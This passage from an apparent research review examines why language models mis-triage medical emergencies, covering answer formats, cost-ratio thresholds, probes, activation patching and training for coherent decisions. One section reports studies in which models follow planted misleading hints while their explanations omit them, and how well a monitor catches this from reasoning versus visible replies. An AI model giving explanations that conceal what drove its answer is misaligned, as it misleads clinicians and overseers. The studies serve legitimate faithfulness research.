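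Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the format matters in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. Under the original prompt, ChatGPT Health had to rely only on the message, ask no questions and choose one of four letters. The researchers gave the same prompt to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using only the variation with a white man, no cue and no obstacle. They also rewrote the cases as a patient might write them and let the models reply either freely or with one letter. Two language models judged which of the four triage levels each free reply matched.

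The table shows how many answers about the four emergency vignettes recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. A range means the two judges disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free reply | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
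| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The six models missed 50% of emergencies when they replied freely and 21% when they had to choose a letter, given the same words from the patient. Some of the free replies that were counted as misses look like good advice. The models typically told the diabetic patient without test results to check his glucose and ketones at once, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The judges scored this as care within 24 to 48 hours because the four-level scale has no level for a conditional plan. About 60% of all free replies made emergency care conditional in this way.

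However, the format can't fully explain ChatGPT Health's behaviour. With the original prompt, the six models always sent the asthma patient whose case included test results to the emergency department, while ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 answers. It also failed to do so in the one variation that the other models were given. The overall rates of 52% and 17% are harder to compare, because the other variations may cause extra misses. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 variations of the asthma case without test results, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all of them and Claude Opus in only seven.

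An earlier version of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' paper made the stronger claim that the answer format, rather than the models' capability, caused the failures. The claim relied on 17 scenarios of their own, including an asthma case in which three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of answers when limited to a letter and in 100% when replying freely. But on the original vignettes, free replies were slightly less accurate than letters overall. They have since withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation rescues the models' performance.

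They also question whether the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. A physician on their team thought other answers were also defensible for someone who could still speak in full sentences. The three physicians in the original study disagreed. The dispute may be partly about values, not just the chance that the attack will worsen. Whether most of the 52% count as missed emergencies depends on which side is right.

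### The case for a badly placed threshold

In a reanalysis dated 28 July 2026, Yamin and colleagues accepted the original physicians' answers and examined where the product's decisions lie on a trade-off curve. They left out the 384 answers about edge cases in which the physicians accepted either the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of the remaining 576 answers, 64 were about emergencies. ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of these emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department.

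Yamin and colleagues then obtained probabilities and recommendations from other models, again in separate conversations. These models all ranked the cases very well (AUROC 0.95 to 0.99). In the main comparison, every model except GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, caught at least 94% of the emergencies, with false-alarm rates of up to 28%. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the product's failure came from an unstated preference for avoiding unnecessary visits, rather than from an inability to recognise emergencies.

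Whether the other models strike a better balance depends on how bad a missed emergency is relative to a false alarm, and on how common emergencies are. With the least favourable combination of their figures, 94% caught and 28% false alarms, a model would miss about 29 fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health on these 576 cases and raise about 92 more false alarms. It would be the better choice for anyone who considers a missed emergency more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. But one case in nine here was an emergency. If the share among a chatbot's users were one in a hundred, the same model would be better only for someone who considers a missed emergency more than about 39 times as bad.

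The most direct evidence for the threshold explanation comes from prompts that stated a cost ratio. At 5:1 or 10:1, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini sent to the emergency department rose by roughly half, and false alarms did not increase. Lowering a threshold would normally increase false alarms too. There were only two emergency patients, so the model may have put one of them just below its old threshold, with few other cases nearby. Alternatively, the instruction may have made its decisions follow its probabilities more closely, which would make it more coherent as well as change its priorities.

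A second analysis added 288 cases from the supplementary tests to the original 960, for a total of 1,248. It counted a case as an emergency if the physicians considered the emergency department at least acceptable, which gave 640 emergencies. The AUROCs were somewhat lower, at 0.88 to 0.94. The starting catch rate was 42%, with 8% false alarms. Stating a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 raised the catch rate by roughly 30% and only marginally increased false alarms. This set covers many more illnesses, but in 448 of the 640 emergencies the physicians would also have accepted a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours, so many of the "misses" were advice they considered reasonable.

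### Defaults and steering across 18 configurations

Yamin and colleagues used the larger set to recover default cost ratios for six models: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash. They ran each at three reasoning levels, for 18 configurations in total. The defaults varied a lot between models and between reasoning levels of the same model, but all gave moderately or much more weight to missed emergencies than to false alarms. A company that changed only the amount of reasoning, perhaps to save money, could therefore change how many patients its product sends to hospital.

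They then stated seven ratios in ordinary language, from 1:100 to 100:1, and recovered the ratio again each time. How well a model followed them depended on its family and on whether it reasoned before replying:

- **GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning** followed the stated ratio closely over most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning.
- **GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning** barely moved. They continued to weigh missed emergencies heavily whatever the prompt stated.
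- **Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5** moved in the right direction at every reasoning level but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios.

Prompts that stated the threshold instead of the ratio had similar effects. Steering worked more reliably here than in the diagnostic experiments, where even GPT-5 with high reasoning sometimes moved the wrong way. The models here are mostly newer and had no separate option to defer, so it is unclear which difference explains the improvement.

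### How much the threshold explains

Something other than the lack of a stated priority must have made ChatGPT Health more reluctant than the other models to recommend emergency care. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of its unsafe behaviour to that lack, but the other models had no stated priority either, and they caught nearly all the emergencies. GPT-5-mini's defaults also leaned towards safety. Even if a stated ratio would have corrected ChatGPT Health's reluctance, that wouldn't mean the lack of one caused it.

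An obvious candidate is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT Health's prompt, and the version tested in January is no longer publicly available. A prompt can shift the balance between over-triage and under-triage even if it doesn't say how bad each error is. In *CARE-Bench*, prompting reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's over-triage from 41.5% to 22.2% but raised its under-triage from 5.2% to 14.8%. If OpenAI's instructions discouraged alarming people unnecessarily, they could have had a similar effect.

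The product also had safeguards outside the model's advice, and at least one behaved strangely. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a suicide helpline appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only his symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results. No plausible weighting of missed crises against unnecessary banners explains this difference, because normal blood tests don't make the helpline less useful to him.

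A different threshold would not have removed the whole gap. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, GPT-5-mini's trade-off curve predicts a higher catch rate than ChatGPT Health achieved. A system that applied any single threshold to GPT-5-mini's probabilities would land on the curve, but the product fell below it, though by much less in the larger set of cases. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this shortfall and suggest that the product may not have applied one consistent set of priorities. Its probabilities might also have differed from those GPT-5-mini stated, because it had different instructions. GPT-5-mini still seems to be the right model for the comparison, because its recommendations agreed with the product's published answers more closely than the other models' did.

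Most of the models in the study were poorly calibrated on these cases, which complicates the claim that their medical assessment was sound. Suppose a model gives the asthma patient a 10% chance of needing emergency care, gives every non-emergency a lower chance, and sends in anyone above 20%. It ranks him correctly above the non-emergencies, and its threshold is cautious, weighting a missed emergency four times as heavily as an unnecessary referral, but it still keeps him at home. The error is in the 10% estimate, so correcting the model's probabilities would be a better remedy than making it give missed emergencies more weight. Choosing a threshold from cases that doctors have already reviewed can compensate for poor calibration, but it doesn't show whether the original error lay in the probabilities or in the priorities.

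The small number of patients affects this analysis as much as the original one. In the 576 cases, an AUROC of 0.95 or more means that a model ranked four vignettes about two men above 32 other vignettes. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence that the models would rank a pulmonary embolism or a ruptured appendix as well. If the improvement is measured from the 31 emergencies the product caught, a rise of roughly half is about 15 more. The product missed only five of the diabetic patient's cases, so at least ten of the 15 would have come from the asthma patient, whose correct answer is the disputed one.

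Two of the four researchers, Christopher Kelly and Eric Horvitz, work at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The other two, Khurram Yamin and Bryan Wilder, are at Carnegie Mellon University, and Yamin did the research during an internship at Microsoft. OpenAI looks better if the missed emergencies came from a problem that a line in the prompt could largely fix than if they came from poor medical judgement. The researchers have published their data and code, so others can check the calculations, and they are frank about the paper's main weaknesses.

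The experiments give fairly good evidence that GPT-5-mini could distinguish these emergencies from the other cases, and that a stated ratio improved its decisions. They give weaker evidence that an unsuitable threshold was the main reason ChatGPT Health missed the emergencies in January.

### Looking inside smaller models

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* They suggest that the answer format interferes after the model has taken in the case. They ran the same 60 vignettes through three small open models, two from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and examined the models' internal activations.

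They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to detect whether the physicians had accepted emergency care for the case. The probe had an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 on activity from the description of the patient, whether or not multiple-choice instructions followed. On activity just before the model answered, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.88 for the Gemma models and about 0.5, no better than guessing, for Qwen. Internal features linked to medical content were active during the description but inactive at the point of answering, where features linked to the multiple-choice instructions dominated.

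This suggests that the models represented the urgency of the case similarly under both formats, and that the format affected how they turned that information into an answer. But a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information it finds, and it can miss information that is there. Qwen still gave an acceptable answer in 45 of the 60 multiple-choice cases, so some information about urgency must have reached its answers by a route that the probe missed. When the researchers altered the features most closely tied to the format in the smallest model, at most two of its 60 answers changed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found the cause.

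The effect of the format also differed between models. Multiple choice lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 17 percentage points but was associated with higher accuracy in the other two, by 10 and 7 points, though the 7-point difference could easily be chance. In 14 cases, the smallest model correctly advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in its free replies but chose "within weeks" in multiple choice. Shuffling which letter stood for which option raised its accuracy from 55% to 70%, about the same as with free replies. The flaw was in how the model handled the answer key, not in how it weighed the harm of missing an emergency.

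None of these models is close in size to the one behind ChatGPT Health, so the study can't establish what went wrong there. But it shows that a model can contain good information about urgency and still give a worse answer for reasons unrelated to its priorities. The threshold and format explanations are also compatible, because in both, the fault occurs after the model has assessed the patient.

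### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Yamin and colleagues varied the stated cost ratio, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues varied the format. An experiment that varied both, on the same model and cases, could show how much each contributes. Researchers would ask the model for the probability of an emergency in a separate conversation. They would then ask for its advice in three formats, as a multiple-choice letter, as free text, and after a scripted exchange in which the patient answers the model's questions. They would test each format with no stated ratio and with several stated ones. Doctors, rather than other language models, would judge the free-text advice, and they would need a category for conditional plans.

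The explanations predict different results:

- If the threshold is at fault, the model should miss mainly the emergencies to which it gives lower probabilities. Stating a ratio should move the cut-off by about the same amount in every format.
- If the format is at fault, the model should sometimes keep patients at home despite giving them a very high probability of an emergency. The recovered ratio should change with the format even when the stated ratio stays the same.
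- If the model's medical assessment is at fault, it should give some emergencies lower probabilities than many harmless cases, so that no threshold could catch them without a flood of false alarms.

The experiment would need dozens of different emergencies, because more variations of the same two patients would add little. It should include several breathing problems, because newer models still sometimes underestimate their urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

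With an open model, researchers could copy the internal activity just before the answer from a free-text run into a multiple-choice run of the same case. If the multiple-choice answer changed to match the free-text advice, that would be much stronger evidence that the format affects the answer at that point. Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan an experiment of this kind, known as activation patching.

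Only OpenAI could run the decisive test on ChatGPT Health itself. It would restore the January version, if it still has it, and repeat the 64 emergency prompts with and without the system prompt. If the misses largely disappeared without the system prompt, OpenAI's instructions would be the most likely cause. If they remained, the next step would be to check what probability the model gave the man with asthma.

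## Can the reasons for a decision be read from the model?

A model has *opaque decision logic* if an observer knows which action it chose but not which probability and costs produced that action. For example, ChatGPT Health told the man with asthma to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That advice fits a 5% chance of an emergency with a threshold of 9% (a cost ratio of 10:1), but it also fits a 40% chance with a threshold of 50% (a ratio of 1:1).

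Researchers can use hundreds of a model's choices to infer how heavily it weighs one kind of error against another, but a patient or doctor usually has only one reply. Reading the reasons directly would be simpler, either from the model's written explanation or from the activity inside its network.

### What explanations leave out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in existing ways of grading clinical reasoning. Faithfulness has to be graded separately from correctness because a model can write a complete and correct argument that did not cause its answer.

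Researchers cannot observe the true cause of an answer, so they usually introduce one by adding a hint to the question. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the hint. *MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 1,804 medical questions and seven kinds of hint, such as a user's suggestion or an appeal to a guideline.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical examination questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% of them correctly. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as the correct one, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half the cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

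Afolabi and colleagues also blanked out the models' reasoning one step at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because a good argument often contains more than one sufficient reason. If a heart tracing and a blood test are each enough to diagnose a heart attack, removing either should not change the diagnosis.

The reasoning text usually reveals more than the reply the user sees. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence to each of 8,627 questions, either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was right. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% after the bare assertion. Attributing the assertion to the patient removed almost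 all of its effect.

On a subset of 1,153 questions, the models' reasoning texts mentioned the added sentence 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of sentence, while their visible replies mentioned it 7% to 90% of the time. The replies were less likely to mention the more influential type of sentence, the bare assertion. GPT-5.4's replies left it out 87% of the time, and in 61% of those replies the model had chosen the wrong option.

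Linzmayer and Elhadad then asked another language model to spot the corrupted decisions. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them from an open model's reasoning text, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It caught at most 32% from visible replies. Companies withhold the full reasoning text of the leading commercial models, so a hospital that uses one must rely on the less informative text.

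Even the full reasoning text can reflect an influence that it doesn't mention. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 texts in which a small open model had followed the misleading sentence but never mentioned it. They cut each text at several points, attached the first part to the question with the misleading sentence removed, and let the model finish. When the sentence had been a fabricated claim, the wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the text. With bare assertions, this happened nearly three-quarters of the way through. The misleading sentence had changed the argument itself, so a reader would have seen only ordinary medical reasoning that reached the wrong answer.

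Hints are somewhat artificial, but explanations can also leave out changes in the medical facts. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited details such as a patient's age or the severity of a condition. In 11 open models, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the answer nor the explanation, which did not mention the new detail. For instance, after the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about mountain sickness, one model still explained how to prevent the acute form. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians rechecked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. But a doctor couldn't have told from most of these explanations whether the model had taken the new detail into account.

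Explanations contain some useful information. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether a model's reasoning about one case helps predict its answer on a similar case. Other language models made the predictions, first without the reasoning and then with it. Across seven tasks, three of them medical, the reasoning provided 30% to 38% of the improvement needed for perfect accuracy. The most it could have provided was 64% to 73%, because the models being predicted sometimes gave different answers to the same question.

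The small model Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose blood glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others. Its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor, and on this task the reasoning provided 77% of the possible improvement. After Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained the model to reason more briefly, it predicted diabetes for about half of the patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented slightly raised glucose as the main risk factor, but the improvement fell to 12%. Further training can therefore make a model's explanations a much poorer guide to its decisions, even if they still name the same main factor.

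### How a sound rationale can hide a value judgement

These experiments planted hints or changed facts about the patient. None of them changed how bad each error would be, which a decision also depends on.

Medical explanations mostly list facts that make a disease more or less likely. Suppose the man with the tight chest adds that the pain does not spread to his arm. The chatbot replies that a heart attack is therefore unlikely and that he should see a doctor within two days. If "unlikely" means 10%, this advice is right only if a missed heart attack is less than nine times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital. Another chatbot might reply that a heart attack is still possible and that he should go to hospital now. A cardiologist could find no medical error in either reply, because they differ only in how bad a missed heart attack is assumed to be compared with an unnecessary night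 in hospital, and neither includes that assumption.

To test whether explanations disclose such a ratio, researchers could put one in the model's instructions, find the patients for whom it changes the advice, and check whether the explanations for those patients mention it. This test would not cover a model's default ratio, which is not in the prompt. Asking the model for its default ratio is unreliable, because the ratios that models report often do not match their choices.

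An experiment on gender shows how easily a model can give medical reasons for a decision that had another cause. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and replaced the gendered words with neutral ones. While an open model read each summary, they inserted internal activity recorded when it had read "The patient is Male" or "The patient is Female". They then asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression.

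The inserted gender signal influenced the answers. In one sample with the female signal, the model wrote that the patient's anxiety, alcohol withdrawal and eviction suggested a risk of depression. In the sample printed beside it, with the male signal, the model found no direct indication of risk. Neither answer gave gender as a reason. These two samples are illustrations and don't show how often this happens, but the researchers know what the explanations left out because they inserted the signal themselves.

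### Looking for the costs inside the network

As a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Liu and colleagues searched these for two things a decision depends on: the patient's risk, and how bad each kind of error would be relative to the other. They used a public dataset that records eight facts about each of 768 women, such as age and blood glucose, and whether she developed diabetes within five years. Four open models, with 7 billion to 70 billion adjustable numbers, classified each woman's risk in a single word, "HIGH" or "LOW".

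The prompts stated 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, in three wordings. The original wording compared the cost of a false negative with that of a false positive and explained both terms. In the first rewording, missing a patient who will develop diabetes was N times as costly as flagging one who won't. In the second, a missed diagnosis was N times more serious than an unnecessary alert. The three wordings mean much the same, so a model that weighs costs properly should respond the same way to each.

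Liu and colleagues read the activations with linear probes, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues did in their study of answer formats. To detect whether a prompt made missed cases or false alarms the more serious error, they averaged the activations from each kind of prompt separately. The probe locates a new activation along the direction from one average to the other and assigns it to the nearer average. They tested each probe on patients they had left out of the averages.

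A probe for the patient's risk had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, depending on the model, about as good as standard statistical methods achieve on these data. A probe for which error was worse also succeeded in every model, and in the largest one, Llama-3.1-70B, it was perfect throughout the first 30 layers.

Liu and colleagues then used a *mirror test* to check whether the answers changed with the costs as they should. Raising the cost of a missed case from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should push a model towards "HIGH". The same increase in the cost of a false alarm relative to a missed case should push it towards "LOW". The table gives the average shift in the log-odds of answering "HIGH" for these two changes in order, so a correct response is a positive shift followed by a negative one.

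| Model | Original wording | First rewording | Second rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | **+0.71, −0.24** | +0.18, +0.04 | −0.14, −0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | **+0.46, −0.67** | +0.15, +0.26 | −1.45, +0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.07, +0.12 | +0.33, +0.22 | +0.14, +0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.27, +0.27 | +0.12, +0.04 | −0.42, −0.51 |

A shift of +0.71 would raise a 50% chance of answering "HIGH" to 67%. Only two of the 12 combinations passed, both larger models with the original wording. With the second rewording, Qwen-2.5-32B shifted strongly in the wrong direction. Telling it that a missed diagnosis was 20 times more serious, instead of twice, made it less likely to answer "HIGH" for all but two of the 768 patients.

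The same two combinations did best on a second test, which checked whether the answers moved in the right order across all the ratios on each side. The answers did so for 78% of patients with Llama-3.1-70B and 85% with Qwen-2.5-32B. No other combination exceeded 38%.

The exact count depends on which ratios one compares. With 10 instead of 20 as the higher cost, Llama-3.1-70B's average shifts have the right signs under all three wordings, and four of the 12 combinations pass. But the smaller models' average shifts still fail under every wording.

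Most of the failures have a pattern. With the original wording, Qwen-2.5-7B moved towards "HIGH" by the same amount whichever error became worse. The model seems to have responded to the larger number without connecting that number to the error it described.

The activations support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues compared the direction in which the activations moved when the cost of missed cases rose with the direction when the cost of false alarms rose. The two should be roughly opposite if a model represents the trade-off properly. In Llama-3.1-70B they were mostly alike, with a shared component making up 68% to 94% of the response. So the models represented which error was worse and how large the number was, but mostly failed to combine the two into a cost ratio.

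### Why finding information does not show that the model uses it

A probe can pick up information that the model does not use. One could probably train a probe to tell whether a patient's record lists blood pressure before glucose, even if the order never affected an answer. The cost probe's perfect score in the early layers is even less surprising, because the prompts contained different words and those layers mostly encode the text. For the same reason, Herrmann and Levinstein require that an internal marker guide what a model writes before anyone calls it a belief.

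In Llama-3.1-70B, the cost probe's score fell by nearly 20% from about layer 31, where the patient's risk and the model's own answer became easiest to read. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with the model combining costs and risk at that point. A similar drop would appear if the information about costs faded as the answer formed.

In the two larger models, the answers tended to change more for patients where the model's activations moved further along the cost direction, with correlations of up to 0.73 in Qwen-2.5-32B. This suggests some connection between the costs and the answers, but something else that varies between patients could affect both the activations and the answers.

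*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between activations and answers in triage. The study gave Qwen-2.5-7B 400 cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. A probe on the model's activations separated the hazardous cases from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model's written replies flagged only 45% of the hazards. Basu and colleagues call this a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

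That figure is hard to interpret, because a catch rate depends on a threshold and an AUROC does not. A model that ranked every case perfectly but raised an alarm only when nearly certain would show the same gap. The mix of cases may also have raised the probe's AUROC. Of the 200 vignettes written by a physician, 132 were hazards, compared with only 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A probe that could only tell which set a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

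Basu and colleagues also ran a more direct test, in which they tried to correct the model's errors using what they had found inside it. They pushed its activations in the direction that separated the hazards it had flagged from those it had missed. In one version, this corrected 6 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 6 of the 65 it had caught. The best version corrected 19 and caused 4 new misses. It still left three-quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected, although a probe could detect nearly all of them.

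Researchers can read information from a direction in a model's activations, but they can only learn whether that direction affects the model's decisions by intervening on it. Experiments of this kind outside medicine have had mixed results. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a direction in a Gemma model that tracked whether gains and losses were realized or unrealized, but shifting the activations either way along it did not reliably change how much risk the model took. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that predicted which tasks a model would prefer, and shifting the activations along it did change the model's choices.

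### What activation patching would add

Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the model, and they say their probes can't replace a test that does, activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the technique with two prompts and three runs. The first prompt, about the location of the Eiffel Tower, produces "Paris", and the second, about the Colosseum, produces "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change. If it doesn't, the information that mattered was somewhere else.

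For medical costs, the two prompts would describe the same woman, one with a ratio of 20:1 and the other with 1:20. Researchers would copy activations from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and see at which layer the answer began to move towards "HIGH". The early and middle layers would be more informative, because late-layer activations already contain the answer.

A second version could check whether the model treats the number as a measure of how bad an error is. Researchers would copy activations from a 20:1 prompt into a 2:1 prompt, and from a 1:20 prompt into a 1:2 prompt. If so, the two copies should push the answer in opposite directions. If both pushed it the same way, the model would be using the size of the number and ignoring which error it belonged to.

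The study would still have other limits. All four models date from 2024 and answered in one word, with no chance to reason first. The records come from a single dataset about one disease in women. The probes read only the last position in the prompt, so they could have missed information stored elsewhere. Newer models may well do better. GPT-5.4, for example, followed stated ratios closely in the triage experiments of Yamin and colleagues, though nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its activations.

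Patching also works best when researchers can vary the cause, as they can with a ratio in the prompt. A model's default trade-off is harder to isolate because there is no sentence to change. When the prompt stated no costs, the four models Liu and colleagues tested answered "HIGH" for 88% to 98% of the women who developed diabetes and for 51% to 72% of those who didn't. Adding a sentence that made the two errors equally costly moved all four towards "LOW". This may mean that their defaults gave more weight to missed cases than to false alarms, but mentioning false alarms at all could have had the same effect.

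## Can a model be trained or built to decide coherently?

The utilities behind a finished model's decisions are hard to find, and outsiders can't look inside commercial models at all. Developers can instead build a system whose probability and utilities are visible from the start. They can train the model to apply any utilities given in the prompt, or take only a probability from the model and have an ordinary program make the decision. Either way, the system needs enough evidence about the patient, so it also matters how models choose questions and tests and how they decide when to stop gathering evidence.

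### Training a model to act on its own probability

In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (October 2026), Yamin and colleagues trained six small open models, three each from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families. A hospital whose data must stay on its own computers might want a small model. The researchers took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets and rewrote them as prose. The datasets covered subjects such as loan defaults, student dropout, hospital readmission and breast tumours.

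They asked each model five times how likely the event was and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same case with a choice to make and the costs of each error, and it reported a probability and an action together. This let them measure two errors separately:

- **The probability shifts when the stakes appear.** Suppose a model gives the man with the tight chest a 10% chance of a heart attack. Told that a missed heart attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it now puts his chance at 30% and sends him to hospital. The advice is right, but the costs have changed an estimate that they have no bearing on.
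- **The action contradicts the probability.** Suppose the model still says 10% but keeps him at home, although the threshold at 10:1 is about 9%. It has misapplied the costs.

There were five pairs of costs, with thresholds of 9.1%, 16.7%, 50%, 83.3% and 90.9%. Each pair appeared in eight framings, such as paying for an intervention, buying insurance, placing a bet, or choosing between a fixed fee and a larger payment that depends on the event. The prompts did not include the threshold, so the model had to work it out.

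The training examples paired the model's own average probability with the action that had the lower expected cost at that probability. Because they never used the true outcome as a target, they teach the model to act consistently with its probabilities but not to make those probabilities more accurate. A model that overstated patients' risk of death twelvefold, as Lee and colleagues' model did on average, would learn to choose actions that fit the overstated risk.

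Before training, when the models gave only a final answer, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same reply. Larger models did hardly any better. Training on answers alone reduced this error for every model in every part of the test. It also reduced how much the probabilities shifted when the costs were stated, from 16 to 24 percentage points before training to between 2 and 12 points after it, allowing for random variation.

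The researchers also trained versions that wrote out their reasoning first. The largest Gemma and the two larger Qwen models then contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions when the framing was familiar, but they had done so in only 5% to 8% before training if the prompt asked them to reason. The smaller models had done so in 15% to 50%, and training cut that rate several-fold. So the training helps most with models that can't already do the calculation when asked, and a hospital with access to a stronger model may gain little from it.

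### What carried over to new subjects and wordings

The researchers kept five subjects out of the training: wildfires, gamma rays, room occupancy, online purchases and heart disease. After answer-only training, five of the six models made contradictory decisions on these subjects at a rate within three percentage points of their rate on the subjects used in training. The sixth model's rate was lower on the new subjects. The probabilities shifted two to three times as much on the new subjects as on those used in training, though still less than before training.

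New framings hardly affected the probabilities but made the decisions worse. When training left out a whole class of framings, such as both kinds of bet, the answer-only models still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions on that class. Three of the models trained to reason did worse on such framings than they had before training, when they were only prompted to reason. The models seem to have learned partly how to handle particular descriptions of costs, so a hospital should state its costs in a form that the training covered and test any new wording.

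There is little evidence on medicine. The study covers heart disease with ten patients and gives no separate result for them. The five cost ratios in the test also appeared in training, so the results don't show how a trained model would handle a new ratio such as 50:1.

### Recognising that a cost is missing

Most real requests for medical advice don't state any costs. To test whether models notice when costs are missing, the researchers replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. For example, instead of the cost of an unnecessary intervention, the model might read that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. The right response was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

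The table shows the range across the six models. A reply was fully correct if it identified what was missing or, when nothing was missing, indicated this and chose the action that followed from its probability.

| System | Identified what was missing, if anything | Wrong decisions on complete cases | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answer only | 11–43% | not given here | at most 30% |
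| Trained, answer only | 85–99.7% | 12–27% | 78–94% |
| Trained, reasoning first | 59–93% | 9–50% | below answer-only for every model |
| Two trained models combined | 85–99.7% | 2–18% | 88–99% for five of the six |

In the first column, the untrained models scored below the 50% that a program would get by always answering that it had enough information. When prompted to reason or given a worked example, the larger untrained models got about 70% of cases fully correct.

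A single model trained to spot missing costs was worse at making decisions when both costs were given. The researchers therefore combined two trained versions of each model into a *routed system*. An answer-only version checks whether both costs are present. If one is missing, it names the missing cost and stops. Otherwise it passes the case to a version trained only on complete cases, which reasons through the costs and decides. The routed system was the best system for five of the six models. For the smallest Gemma model, it was up to two points worse than the answer-only version alone.

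An auditor can redo this system's calculation, because the prompt contains the costs and the reply contains a probability and either an action or the name of the missing cost. But the auditor can't tell from the reply whether the probability is accurate.

### Leaving the calculation to a program

A program can do the sum without error, which leaves the language model to supply the numbers. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, described an early system of this type. The user provides a goal, a list of possible actions and some background text. The procedure then has four steps:

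1. The language model lists unknown factors that affect the goal and a few plausible values for each. Three factors with three values each give 27 possible states.
2. The model rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A fixed table converts the words to numbers, and the program scales them so that they add up to 1 for each factor. It treats the factors as independent and draws a random sample of states.
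3. The program pairs the sampled states with the actions, and the model ranks small batches of these pairs by how well they serve the user's goal. The program then finds the utilities that best fit the rankings. It assumes that the chance of outcome i ranking above outcome j is exp(U_i)/(exp(U_i) + exp(U_j)), where U is an outcome's utility. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model.
4. The program averages each action's utility over the sampled states and picks the action with the highest average.

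DeLLMa improved accuracy on farming and investment decisions by up to 40% over other ways of prompting the same models. It is attractive for medicine mainly because a user can inspect every forecast and utility, as with the expert systems of the 1980s.

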